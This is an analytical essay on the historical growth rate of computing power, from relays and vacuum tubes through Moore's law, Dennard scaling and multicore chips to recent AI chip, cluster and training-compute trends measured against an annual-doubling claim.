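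The most damaging reply came from a former chip designer, who used Wikipedia's list of record prices. On that list, computing per dollar improved a hundredfold in the six years to 2003, again in the nine years to 2012, and again in the 11 years to the RX 7600. The doubling time therefore rose from 11 months to 16 and then 20, so by this measure it has been getting longer. The list is unreliable, as noted above, but the author's case also depends on the RX 7600.

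Chip prices since then also support the sceptics. Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU* reports that the AI company Anthropic agreed to buy about 400,000 of Google's Ironwood chips for about $10 billion, or $25,000 each. Stanford slides list Ironwood's peak as 2,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 92 billion per dollar. The H100 delivers 32 billion per dollar at its dense 16-bit rate and the post's price of $30,603.

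The gain from one to the other is 2.8-fold. A doubling time of 0.93 years requires a gain of 4.4-fold in two years and 9.4-fold in three. The Ironwood price may include racks and other equipment, so the chip alone could be better value than this comparison suggests. But Nvidia's chips of the same generation do not appear to be far ahead. The research firm SemiAnalysis found in 2026 that Ironwood offered up to 50 percent more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300.

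There may have been no progress under Kurzweil's rule of plotting only the best machine. The RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale in 2022 for $1,600, has a peak of 330 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. That is 206 billion per dollar, more than twice Ironwood's figure. Peak speed per dollar exaggerates the card's value for AI, because it has too little memory to replace Ironwood in a data centre, but the LessWrong chart included the RX 7600 on the same measure.

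If the H100 is the starting point, a thousandfold gain by the end of 2030 would now require another 350-fold increase in about four years, or a doubling every six months. The author expected that growing demand for AI could make chips cheaper, but memory chips have so far become more expensive. Blockworks' *Friday Charts* reported in 2026 that the price of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, had risen tenfold in a year.

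## What drove the growth, and why did its rate change?

For the first two decades, computers got faster mainly because their switches did. Since the 1970s they have got faster mainly by doing more calculations at once. A machine's speed is its clock rate multiplied by the calculations it completes per tick, so one can split the growth of the record machines in two:

| Period | Doublings in speed | From a faster clock | From more calculations per tick |
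|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Mark I to ENIAC (1944–1946) | 10.6 | 14.9 | −4.3 |
| ENIAC to CDC 6600 (1946–1964) | 9.2 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| CDC 6600 to Cray-1 (1964–1976) | 5.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Cray-1 to LineShine (1976–2026) | 34.0 | 4.3 | 29.7 |

(The Mark I's tick here is the 0.3-second cycle in which it did one addition. ENIAC's clock ran at 100,000 ticks per second, and an addition took 20 of them. The last two rows use peak speeds.)

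LineShine's clock runs at 1.55 billion ticks per second (1.55 GHz), slower than that of a good desktop computer in 2001. Of the 29.7 doublings in the last column, 15.5 come from joining 45,360 processor chips together. The other 14.2 come from fitting more arithmetic onto each chip, which is what most of the progress in chip-making has gone into.

### Faster switches

Many of a computer's switches can't act until the ones before them have finished, so switching time limits the clock rate. A relay takes several milliseconds to switch because an electromagnet has to move a metal contact, while a vacuum tube takes about a microsecond or less because only electrons move. The one-time change from relays to vacuum tubes explains most of ENIAC's lead over the Mark I.

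Tubes also limited the size of a machine. ENIAC had about 18,000 of them and drew some 150 kilowatts, and a tube failed every day or two. The first transistors, from the late 1940s, were no faster than tubes, but they were smaller, cooler and more reliable. Better transistors then raised the clock rate, and by 1964 the CDC 6600 ran at 10 million ticks per second.

All this happened before integrated circuits, which put many components on one piece of silicon, affected the record. IBM's Stretch of 1961 used individually wired transistors and carried out 1.2 million instructions per second. That is 20 doublings from one calculation per second in 1940, a third of all the doublings up to LineShine.

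### Moore's law and its three rates

By the mid-1960s, wiring separate transistors together had become a large part of a computer's cost, and integrated circuits offered a way to avoid it. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package. But a larger circuit is more likely to contain a flaw that ruins it, so beyond some point the cost per component rises again. In 1965, that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. This number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975, which is about 2^16, or ten doublings from 64.

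In the article, Moore also forecast that the cost per component would fall tenfold in five years. This is equivalent to components per dollar doubling every 18 months, although Moore did not put it that way and there is no sign that the later "18 months" figure came from this forecast.

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth since 1959 into its causes. Annual doubling over those 16 years meant a 65,000-fold rise. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called circuit and device cleverness, mostly ways of wasting less of the chip's surface. The newest memory chips wasted so little surface that he expected at most another factor of four from this source.

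Larger chips and finer lines together had accounted for 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months. Moore concluded that by the end of the decade, the number of components on a chip would double about every two years. The Computer History Museum's *1965* says instead that the rate was slower because his newer data included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips.

The slowdown came sooner than Moore expected. He had based his forecast on charge-coupled memories, a new type that packed data very tightly. According to Mollick (2006), a history of Moore's law, these memories failed because natural background radiation disturbed them. Moore predicted the new rate correctly but overestimated the number of components.

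The third rate, a doubling every 18 months, is for computer performance. In an interview quoted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, Moore says he thinks it came from his Intel colleague David House, who reasoned that components were doubling every two years and transistors were also getting faster, so performance would double every 18 months. Mollick could not find anyone able to trace the figure to its source. Jurvetson, on steve.blog, calls it a blend of Moore's two rates, since it lies halfway between them. House's explanation is more convincing because it shows why the figure came to describe speed.

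| Version | What doubles | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | components on the chip with the cheapest components | 12 months |
| Moore, 1975 | components on the most complex chips | 24 months |
| House | computer performance | 18 months |
| Mollick, late 1970s to mid-1990s | transistors per square millimetre of memory chip | 26 months |

The last row is a measurement based on 43 memory chips. Mollick gives their growth as 31 percent a year. This is evidently a logarithmic rate, since an ordinary annual rate of 31 percent would mean a doubling every 31 months.

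House's figure fits the 1980s and 1990s fairly well. Desktop clock rates rose from about 5 million ticks per second in 1981 to 2 billion around 2000, doubling every 26 months. Adding components raised performance less than proportionally. *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* (2019), a review of three decades of microprocessor data, cites Pollack's rule, that a processor's performance rises with the square root of its circuit area. If that holds for components too, doubling them gives 1.4 times the performance. Together with the faster clock, this would double performance every 17 months. By the review's figures, measured performance on a single task doubled every 20 months in the late 1990s.

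People confused the three rates partly because all three were called "Moore's law". In the Scientific American interview *Gordon E. Moore*, Moore complained that writers often quoted a doubling time of 18 months, which he had never said. A reprinted graph also helped give the law its reputation for precision. Moore had plotted only chips close to the limit of what was possible, and he left out 1965 to 1968 because no product in those years came near that limit. According to Mollick, Moore's business partner Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in two popular articles in 1977 without explaining how the chips had been chosen, so readers saw nearly 20 years of unbroken growth.

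None of the three rates covers 1940 to 1959. Moore's data begin in 1959 with the first planar transistor, the flat type that made integrated circuits practical, and House was describing microprocessors. Moore's annual doubling lasted at most 16 years and described component counts, so it isn't evidence that computing power has doubled every year since 1940.

### What happens when a transistor shrinks

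House could count on faster transistors because smaller ones switch faster. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out how to shrink a transistor so that it would still work properly. Dividing all its dimensions and voltages by the same factor, and multiplying the concentration of added impurities in the silicon by that factor, keeps the electric field inside the transistor the same, so the smaller transistor behaves like the larger one. The IBM team tested this by reducing a transistor fivefold, from a channel length of 5 micrometres to 1 micrometre. When they rescaled the axes by five, the two devices' measured curves nearly matched.

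A typical new generation of chips shrinks every length to 0.7 of its previous value. The calculation below follows the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012), with a second column for what happens if the voltage does not fall:

| Quantity | Voltage falls to 0.7 | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Capacitance (charge needed per volt) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
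| Switching delay | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Possible clock rate | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Energy per switch (capacitance × voltage²) | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| Power per transistor (energy × clock rate) | 0.49 | 1 |
| Power per square millimetre | 1 | 2.04 |

In the first column, one shrink fits twice as many transistors on the same area of silicon, and each switches 43 percent faster, so the chip does nearly three times as much switching per second without giving off more heat. In the second column, the chip switches as much as in the first but produces twice the heat. Keeping the clock rate unchanged limits the increase, but heat per square millimetre still rises by 43 percent if every transistor switches as often as before.

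The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) calls Dennard's rule necessary for decades of Moore's law but not sufficient. Engineers also had to make the smaller transistors, and ordinary printing with light could not shrink them fast enough. In the decade to 2019, the minimum spacing of a chip's features shrank to about 0.8 of its previous value every two years, which raises density by only 56 percent. Density still nearly doubled every two years because engineers also turned transistors on their side and stacked electrical contacts on top of them. Much of the growth was again coming from clever design, a source of gains that Moore had expected to run out in the 1970s.

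### Why clock speeds stalled

Chip makers followed Dennard's voltage rule for only about a decade. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues show in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that microprocessors stayed at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s so that new chips would work with existing equipment. Progress continued despite the heat because the industry had switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that draws current mainly while switching. A CMOS processor used about a tenth as much power as its predecessor. Once that saving was used up, chip makers had to lower the voltage, which fell roughly in proportion to feature size until it reached about 1.3 volts.

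The supply voltage could not go much lower because transistors leak current. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal, the gate, passes a threshold. This threshold has to fall along with the supply voltage, or the transistor switches too slowly. But some current flows even below the threshold, and it depends on the temperature rather than on the transistor's size. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that this leakage grows 100-fold for roughly every 160 millivolts the threshold drops. Lowering the threshold by one 0.7 step, from 300 to 210 millivolts, would therefore increase the leakage about 13-fold.

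Dennard and colleagues noticed this exception in 1974. They pointed out that cooling the chip in proportion would in principle solve the problem, but a single 0.7 scaling step would take the chip from room temperature to about −63 °C. They concluded that designers would have to accept the leakage. It did little harm for another 25 years, because threshold voltages were still high and the leakage started from a very low level.

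Clock rates kept rising for a few years after the voltage stopped falling. Designers had long been raising them faster than transistors improved, by dividing each instruction into shorter steps, and power per unit of area had grown 30-fold since the mid-1980s. The *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* reports a peak of about 100 watts per square centimetre in the mid-2000s. The filament of a household light bulb gives off about 70. Chips that exceed this peak are very hard to cool, so clock rates levelled off at around 3.5 GHz.

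The wires had become a problem too. Thinner wires have more resistance, so signals between transistors did not speed up as the chips shrank.

Fortune (2015) reports Intel's own figures for progress since its first chips, a 3,500-fold gain in performance and a 90,000-fold gain in energy efficiency. These gains are surprisingly small for more than 40 years. They probably describe single transistors, since Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, ran at 740 kHz, and 3,500 times that is 2.6 GHz. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a processor rose from 2,300 to more than a billion.

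### Calculations per kilowatt-hour

The end of voltage scaling also slowed progress in energy efficiency. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, collected data on computers from 1946 to 2009 and found that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years. That makes 40 doublings, a gain of about a trillion-fold. Computer speed doubled at about the same rate, so the computers in his data got faster mainly by doing more computation with the same amount of electricity. The record machines of 2008 to 2013, by contrast, got faster in large part by using more electricity.

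Koomey's trend begins with vacuum tubes, so Dennard scaling alone can't explain it. Replacing tubes with transistors saved energy, and so did each later reduction in transistor size. From 1990 to 2019, the energy per switching event fell about 2,000-fold. Lowering the voltage from 5 volts to about 1 accounts for a factor of 25, because the energy depends on the square of the voltage. Smaller dimensions gave another factor of about 50, and better materials account for most of the rest.

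With the voltage stuck near 1 volt, the largest saving per step is no longer available. Koomey later found that efficiency at full load had doubled only about every 2.6 years since 2000, a 14-fold gain per decade compared with 83-fold at the earlier rate. This doubling time is close to the 33 months for the record machines since 2013.

### Many processors working together

Chip makers still had more transistors to use each year. One option was to build a more complex processor that does more per clock tick, for example by predicting which instructions will come next. After clock rates stalled, such improvements raised performance on a single task by about 40 percent every two years, or a doubling every four years. By Pollack's rule, a 40 percent gain requires twice the area. Two of the simpler processors, or "cores", fit in that doubled area and can do twice the work of one.

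Using several slower cores instead of one fast core also saves power. Suppose a core running at half speed needs only 0.7 of the voltage. Two such cores do as much work as one fast core and use 2 × 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.49 of its power. This helps only if the work can be divided between the cores, and how much it helps depends on the task.

Gene Amdahl, a designer of IBM mainframes, examined the problem in 1967. If a fraction p of a job has to run one step after another, n processors speed it up by

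speed-up = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/n)

If one hour of a ten-hour job can't be divided among processors, p is 0.1. With 100 processors, the other nine hours shrink to 5.4 minutes and the job takes 1.09 hours, a speed-up of 9.2. Even with unlimited processors, the job would still take at least an hour, so the speed-up can't exceed 10.

John Gustafson pointed out that people with bigger computers usually take on bigger problems. A forecaster with 100 processors may prefer a far more detailed forecast to a quicker one. If the divisible part grows with the number of processors and the other part doesn't, the formula becomes

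speed-up = p + (1 − p) × n

In the same ten hours, 100 processors now complete the one hour of indivisible work plus 900 hours of divisible work. One processor would need 901 hours, so the speed-up is about 90.

The two laws don't contradict each other, because Amdahl's applies to a fixed job and Gustafson's to a fixed running time. Supercomputer records follow Gustafson's law, since a machine's owner may choose the size of the Linpack problem. Under Amdahl's law, LineShine's 13.8 million cores could reach 80 percent of their possible speed on a fixed job only if no more than one part in 55 million of the work couldn't be divided among them.

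Many ordinary programs have a much larger part that can't be split among cores, which is why extra cores raised the SPEC speed scores so much less than the rate scores. Each extra core also uses power, and energy per calculation was falling more slowly, so by the mid-2010s adding cores was contributing less to growth too.

### Chips built for one kind of arithmetic

The newest source of growth is specialisation. A general-purpose processor spends much of its energy fetching and ordering instructions and moving data, and only a little on arithmetic. A graphics processor applies one instruction to many numbers at once, which spreads this overhead across them. Chips built for a single purpose, such as multiplying the matrices in neural networks, reduce it further. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2005 that reformulating a task to need less computation, sometimes with special hardware, could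 cut its power use by orders of magnitude, more than any other method.

Fortune (2024) describes such chips as a way around Moore's law, which it says no longer strictly holds. It adds that they excel at particular tasks but not at everything. Jurvetson regards Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, as halfway between a graphics processor and a chip made only for AI. A large part of the advertised gain comes from arithmetic on numbers stored in fewer bits.

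The advantage of specialisation can be small for traditional scientific work, since LineShine comes close to El Capitan's efficiency without accelerators. Like the cleverness in Moore's 1975 analysis, specialisation can also provide only limited gains, because there is only so much overhead to remove. Those gains have not run out yet, but once a chip uses nearly all its energy for useful arithmetic, further gains have to come from reducing the energy that arithmetic needs.

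### Why was the growth so regular?

Each source of growth weakened over time, but computing power kept rising at rates that look steady on a logarithmic chart. One explanation is that the industry used Moore's forecast as a schedule. Factories, machine tools and chip designs all have to be ready at the same time, and companies can use a published rate to anticipate what the others will be doing.

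Mollick explains that competition enforced the pace, because a company lost customers if it moved too slowly or if it delayed a product to leap ahead. Around 1980, most American companies were late with the 64K generation of memory chips because they were trying out techniques meant for the next generation. In earlier years the whole 64K generation would have arrived late, but this time Japanese companies, which had improved their existing designs instead, reached the market almost two years before the Americans and took it over.

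This accounts well for the steady growth in chip density from about 1980. It can't account for the growth before 1965, when there was no forecast to follow, and Moore told Mollick that he doubted anyone was planning a business around the 1975 version of his forecast. Physical limits can also prevent companies from meeting a schedule. Intel expected its Pentium 4 design to reach about 10 GHz, but the fastest version reached only 3.8 GHz.

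The computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis find the self-fulfilling explanation too weak, and emphasise successive technologies instead. Their model starts with the number of people using a technology, n, out of N possible users:

dn/dt = a × n × (1 − n/N)

While a technology has few users, each user wins over others at a steady rate, and growth is nearly exponential. Once most potential users have adopted it, few people are left to persuade, and the curve flattens into an S shape. Companies anticipate this slowdown and switch to a newer technology that is still on the steep part of its own curve. Denning and Lewis argue that improvement has to happen in chips, in complete systems and among users at the same time, because otherwise the slowest of the three would hold back the others. Users matter because they pay for the chip factories, whose cost doubles about every four years.

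The history from relays to specialised chips fits this description, including the decades before Moore. But the model explains why growth continued better than it explains why growth was regular. A series of S-curves makes a straight line only if each new technology arrives on time and improves by a suitable amount, and nothing in the equation guarantees either. The equation also describes the number of users, not the speed of a machine. Denning and Lewis expected exponential growth to last for many more decades, but their model is hard to prove wrong because it allows for a new technology at any time.

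The third explanation is that the industry kept increasing its research effort. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. This measure of effort doubled roughly every decade, while density kept doubling about every two years. If progress is proportional to effort, the workforce of the early 1970s would now need 36 years to double density once.

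Chip researchers' productivity may have fallen by less than a factor of 18, because they also worked on power consumption, reliability and new kinds of circuit, which density doesn't measure. The easy improvements would also have lasted longer if fewer people had worked on chips. But it is hard to dispute that productivity fell, and this contradicts Jurvetson's view that growth in computing is independent of the economy. Kurzweil's equations left out the increasing difficulty of each step, which in chip density cancelled out the extra effort almost exactly.

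Effort and difficulty would be unlikely to match so closely if they were unrelated. The industry's schedule could explain the match, because companies knew how fast they had to improve and spent whatever that took. On this reading, the pace was steady after about 1980 because companies were working to a shared target, and their research spending allowed them to keep meeting it for so long. Between 1940 and 1965 there was no common schedule, and the jump to ENIAC made growth uneven.

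## Has computing for AI grown faster than once-a-year doubling?

Total computing power for AI has grown faster than once-a-year doubling, but computing power per chip and per dollar has not. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now doubles about every nine months, and the computing used in the largest training runs doubles about every five months. The speed of a single chip in a fixed number format takes more than two years to double, and the computing that a dollar buys takes about 21 months. Companies made up the difference by spending far more each year.

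### Single chips

Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 180 chips for AI, such as graphics processors and Google's TPUs. It includes chips that have been used to train a notable AI model, that a major cloud company rents out for AI work, or that were clearly built for AI. Peak speed on 16-bit numbers has risen by 36 percent a year, according to Epoch AI, or doubled every 2.3 years. An annual doubling would have made chips about five times as fast in that time, instead of twice as fast.

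Older estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) also found a doubling time of 2.3 years for 32-bit numbers, with a range of 2.1 to 2.6, using AI chips from 2010 to 2023. A much larger set of 1,948 graphics processors from 2006 to 2021, most of them not made for AI, improved at nearly the same rate. The slowest estimate, an early one Epoch AI made from the database, is about 20 percent a year, or a doubling every 3.8 years. None of these estimates is close to the 100 percent a year that an annual doubling requires.

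### Gains from shorter numbers

All those rates are for a fixed number format, but AI developers have switched to shorter formats because training an AI model tolerates a lot of rounding. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), developers mostly used 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, moved to 16 bits late in that decade, and have since been moving to 8.

NVIDIA's data-centre chips show how much this matters. The table gives peak speeds, in trillions of operations per second, for the P100, released in April 2016, and for the H100 and Rubin chips compared earlier. NVIDIA had just begun shipping Rubin in the autumn of 2026, so the table covers about ten and a half years.

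| Format | P100 (2016) | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Gain, P100 to Rubin | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 11 | 67 | 130 | 12-fold | 35 months |
| 16-bit | 21 | 990 | 4,000 | 190-fold | 17 months |
| Fastest available | 21 (16-bit) | 1,980 (8-bit) | 35,000 (4-bit) | 1,700-fold | 12 months |

So this family of chips has kept up with an annual doubling, but only if a 4-bit operation in 2026 counts the same as a 16-bit operation in 2016.

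Even the 16-bit row contains a large one-time gain. The P100's successor, the V100, came out 14 months later with tensor cores, which are special circuits for multiplying matrices. The tensor cores did about 120 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 31 trillion for the V100's ordinary circuits. The V100's 32-bit speed was only about 1.5 times the P100's.

The H100's speeds in the Epoch AI data show roughly how much of the gain comes from shorter numbers and how much from specialised circuits. Its ordinary circuits do 67 trillion operations per second at 32 bits and 130 trillion at 16 bits, so halving the length of the numbers about doubles the speed. Moving the 16-bit work to the specialised circuits, called tensor cores, makes it about seven and a half times as fast, and going down to 8 bits doubles the speed again. The H100 therefore does 8-bit work about 30 times as fast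 as ordinary 32-bit work, with a factor of four from shorter numbers and the rest from the tensor cores.

The H100 gains more speed from using fewer bits than most chips do. In the 2023 study, chips with tensor cores or similar circuits were on average about 8 times as fast at 16 bits as at 32, 13 times as fast at 8 bits and 18 times as fast at 4 bits. An eightfold gain is three doublings, which take about seven years at the usual rate.

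Gains from shorter number formats run out, because going from 32 bits to 4 takes only three halvings and a 4-bit number can already take only 16 different values. Developers also can't benefit from a new format until they find a way to use it without degrading the model, which can take years, so a new chip's peak speed tends to exceed what people can achieve in practice.

### Computing per dollar

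These are the main estimates of how quickly the computing that a dollar buys has grown, after adjusting for inflation:

| Estimate | Chips | Period | Number format | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 AI chips | 2010–2023 | 32-bit | 39% | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | graphics processors in general | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Pilz and colleagues | 57 leading AI clusters | 2019–2025 | 16-bit | 36% | 2.3 years |
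| Epoch AI, latest | 24 AI chips | 2023–2025 | adjusted for length | 49% | 1.7 years |

The latest figure looks like an acceleration, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.4 to 2.3 years for the latest doubling time, and the 2023 estimate of 2.1 years had a range of 1.6 to 2.9. Even the fastest of these rates is slower than the one in Nordhaus's data for 1995 to 2006, when the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every 14 months.

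The latest estimate differs from the others in two ways. It weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it in each quarter, so a cheap chip that hardly anybody bought has little effect. It also multiplies the number of operations per second by the number of bits in each, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement. For example, an H100 can do 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 1,980 trillion at 8, and both come to 15,840 trillion "bit-operations" per second.

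This adjustment removes most, but probably not all, of the effect of shorter formats. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300 of 2025 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 at 5.5 times the price, or 37 times the performance per dollar. Its plain 16-bit speed is only about 120 times the P100's. The higher figure probably comes from a shorter format, for which the chip has proportionally more circuits. At 16 bits, performance per dollar would have grown about 22-fold in a little over nine years, doubling every 25 months instead of every 21 or 22.

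Growth from 2023 to 2025 was also very uneven. The computing that an average dollar bought grew by just 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while most purchases were of H100s at nearly unchanged prices. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell. The measured growth rate therefore depends heavily on which dates a study covers.

Some chips offer much more computing power per dollar than the average. Google's TPU v6e does 3.6 trillion bit-operations per second for each dollar, compared with 1.4 trillion for the average chip sold at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and NVIDIA's at what customers pay, which includes NVIDIA's large profit, so the difference would be smaller for an outside buyer.

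The best buy can also depend on the format. The 2023 study found that AMD's RX 7900 XTX gaming card did the most 32-bit arithmetic per dollar. At 4 bits, NVIDIA's RTX 4090 was about ten times better value.

### All the AI chips sold

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown faster than an annual doubling. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that it had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is a doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold, or a doubling every four and a half months. Growth may have kept slowing since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. Buyers may also have been between generations of chips, as NVIDIA had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

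These figures describe new chips, and installed capacity can grow at a different rate for a while. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In November 2026, it estimated that capacity had grown 2.6-fold over the latest year, doubling in just under nine months. One would expect this slowdown after a surge in sales, which makes a small stock grow very fast. If sales then settle at 2.5-fold growth a year, the stock's growth settles at the same rate.

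Epoch AI expresses these totals in "H100 equivalents", which compare each chip's peak speed at 8 bits with an H100's. A seventh-generation Google TPU, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. The totals are based on sales, so they include chips that don't yet have a building or a power supply, and chips that have since failed.

AI computing capacity is now doubling in half the time that the world's general-purpose computing capacity took from 1986 to 2007. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated that general-purpose capacity grew by 58 percent a year over that period, doubling every 18 months. At that rate it grew about 15,000-fold, while an annual doubling would have produced a two-million-fold gain. The shorter doubling times of 12 to 16 months given earlier for their work are for total capacity, which probably includes special-purpose processors such as graphics chips.

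The world's computing power as a whole may be growing more slowly than the part used for AI. Hilbert and López counted nearly all general-purpose computers, from pocket calculators to supercomputers. AI chips are a new category that started from almost nothing, so their total computing power would grow faster than that of all computers even if they only replaced older machines. Some of the money spent on them would otherwise have gone to other computers.

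### Capacity for running agents

The fastest recent growth is in a narrower measure, the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). This capacity rose 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a rate that would double it every five and a half months.

Arithmetic speed alone is a poor guide to how well a chip runs a finished model. The chip must read a large part of the model from memory to produce each new word, so memory often limits the speed, as it does on HPCG. NVIDIA's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, has only a seventh of the H100's computing power. Pilz and colleagues note that it still runs some models about as fast as the H100 because its memory is fast.

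To allow for this, Epoch AI built an index that includes memory and the links between chips as well as operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a guide to its hardware research, dates the index to November 2026. The same chips provided 2.6 times as much raw computing but 4.6 times as much capacity for agents, so each unit of raw computing became about 1.8 times as useful for agents. This is probably because newer chips have better memory and faster links.

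This reverses an older pattern. Epoch AI's study of 2010 to 2023 found that the memory capacity and memory speed of AI chips doubled only about every four years, far more slowly than their arithmetic speed. An index of this kind would probably have grown more slowly than raw computing in those years. One year of catching up is too short to establish a trend.

### The largest clusters

To train a large model, a developer must connect thousands of chips into a cluster. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 such clusters and measured growth across the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up between January 2019 and March 2025. Peak 16-bit speed grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips per cluster and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Chips improved faster in these clusters than in the market as a whole because the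 owners of the largest clusters usually buy the newest chips.

The record grew more slowly than this. Summit, an American government machine with 27,648 V100s, led at the beginning of 2019. Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, led in March 2025 with 200,000 H100s and similar chips, and was a little over 50 times as fast. The record therefore doubled about every 13 months, slightly slower than once a year.

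The two results differ because Summit was exceptionally large for its time. The nine-month figure comes from a line fitted through all 57 clusters, and most of the clusters that opened in 2019 and 2020 were much smaller than Summit. The team found several other machines from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend, but had too little data on those years to include them. The nine-month figure describes the typical large cluster better, but it exaggerates how fast the size of the largest cluster grew.

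Since August 2024, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, clearly faster than once a year. The largest in August 2024 had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s. By November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Over a similar period, the TOP500 record for 64-bit arithmetic rose by about a quarter.

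Private money explains much of the difference. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the leading company clusters grew 2.7-fold a year, while the leading government and university clusters grew 1.9-fold a year, doubling every 13 months. El Capitan, the fastest public machine in March 2025, had 22 percent of Colossus's 16-bit speed.

AI clusters have grown mainly by using more electricity, as supercomputers did from 2008 to 2013. Their power consumption doubled roughly every year, while the calculations per second from each watt rose by 34 percent a year, so about 70 percent of the doublings came from extra power. Summit needed 13 megawatts and Colossus about 300.

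The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI clusters, since companies often keep theirs secret, and it includes none of Apple's. Its speeds are all theoretical peaks, so a cluster with slow connections between its chips could have a high listed speed and still train large models poorly.

### Training compute

Among measures of AI computing, training compute has the longest data series and the shortest doubling times. OpenAI reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. In 2022, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues used data on many more models and found a doubling time of about six months since 2010. Human Progress notes that the doubling time before 2010 was about 21 months.

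Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. This is faster than annual doubling but slower than the rate OpenAI found. The plausible range is fourfold to sixfold a year, or a doubling time of 4.6 to 6 months. At Epoch AI's central estimate, compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, while OpenAI's rate would have produced more than a million-fold growth. OpenAI's data probably captured a one-time change, as researchers went from using one or two graphics cards to hundreds of chips.

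Training compute can grow faster than any computer does, because it also depends on how long the computer runs:

training compute = peak speed of the cluster × share of the peak achieved × length of the run

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run in one Epoch AI summary, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. To train such a model in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 percent of peak speed, a typical share, a cluster would need a peak of 1.4 × 10^20 operations per second, or about 146,000 H100s at 16 bits. Running the same cluster for 200 days would double the training compute.

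The length of the largest AI training runs grew 1.4-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the fastest company clusters grew threefold a year, measuring each cluster in its fastest number format. Multiplied together, these rates give 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute, the same rate that Sevilla and a colleague found for the largest models from 2018 to 2024. Nearly a quarter of the doublings came from longer runs, so a doubling time of five or six months for training compute isn't evidence that computers are improving that fast.

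The largest training runs have also taken a growing share of the world's AI computing. If the computing used for the largest run grows fivefold in a year and the computing power of chips sold grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of new computing doubles. This has been possible because, as Epoch AI argues, most AI computing probably doesn't go to the leading developers.

### How much is better hardware, and how much is money?

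The computing power sold in any quarter is the money spent multiplied by the computing that each dollar buys. In the Epoch AI data, buyers spent $38.5 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2024 and $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025, both in 2025 dollars. That is 1.56 times as much. Each dollar bought 1.80 times as much computing, so the total grew

1.56 × 1.80 = 2.8-fold

Extra spending and better value from hardware multiply together, so their contributions can be compared fairly by counting doublings. The 2.8-fold gain that year equals 1.49 doublings. Extra spending supplied 0.64 of them, or 43 percent of the growth, and better value from hardware supplied 0.85, or 57 percent.

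That year was unusual. The same calculation for the whole period covered by the data gives a different answer:

| Period | Computing sold | Spending | Computing per dollar | Share of growth from spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early to late 2023 | 4.0-fold | 4.1-fold | 0.97-fold | all of it |
| Late 2023 to late 2024 | 3.6-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 71% |
| Late 2024 to late 2025 | 2.8-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.8-fold | 43% |
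| Whole period | 40-fold | 16-fold | 2.5-fold | 75% |

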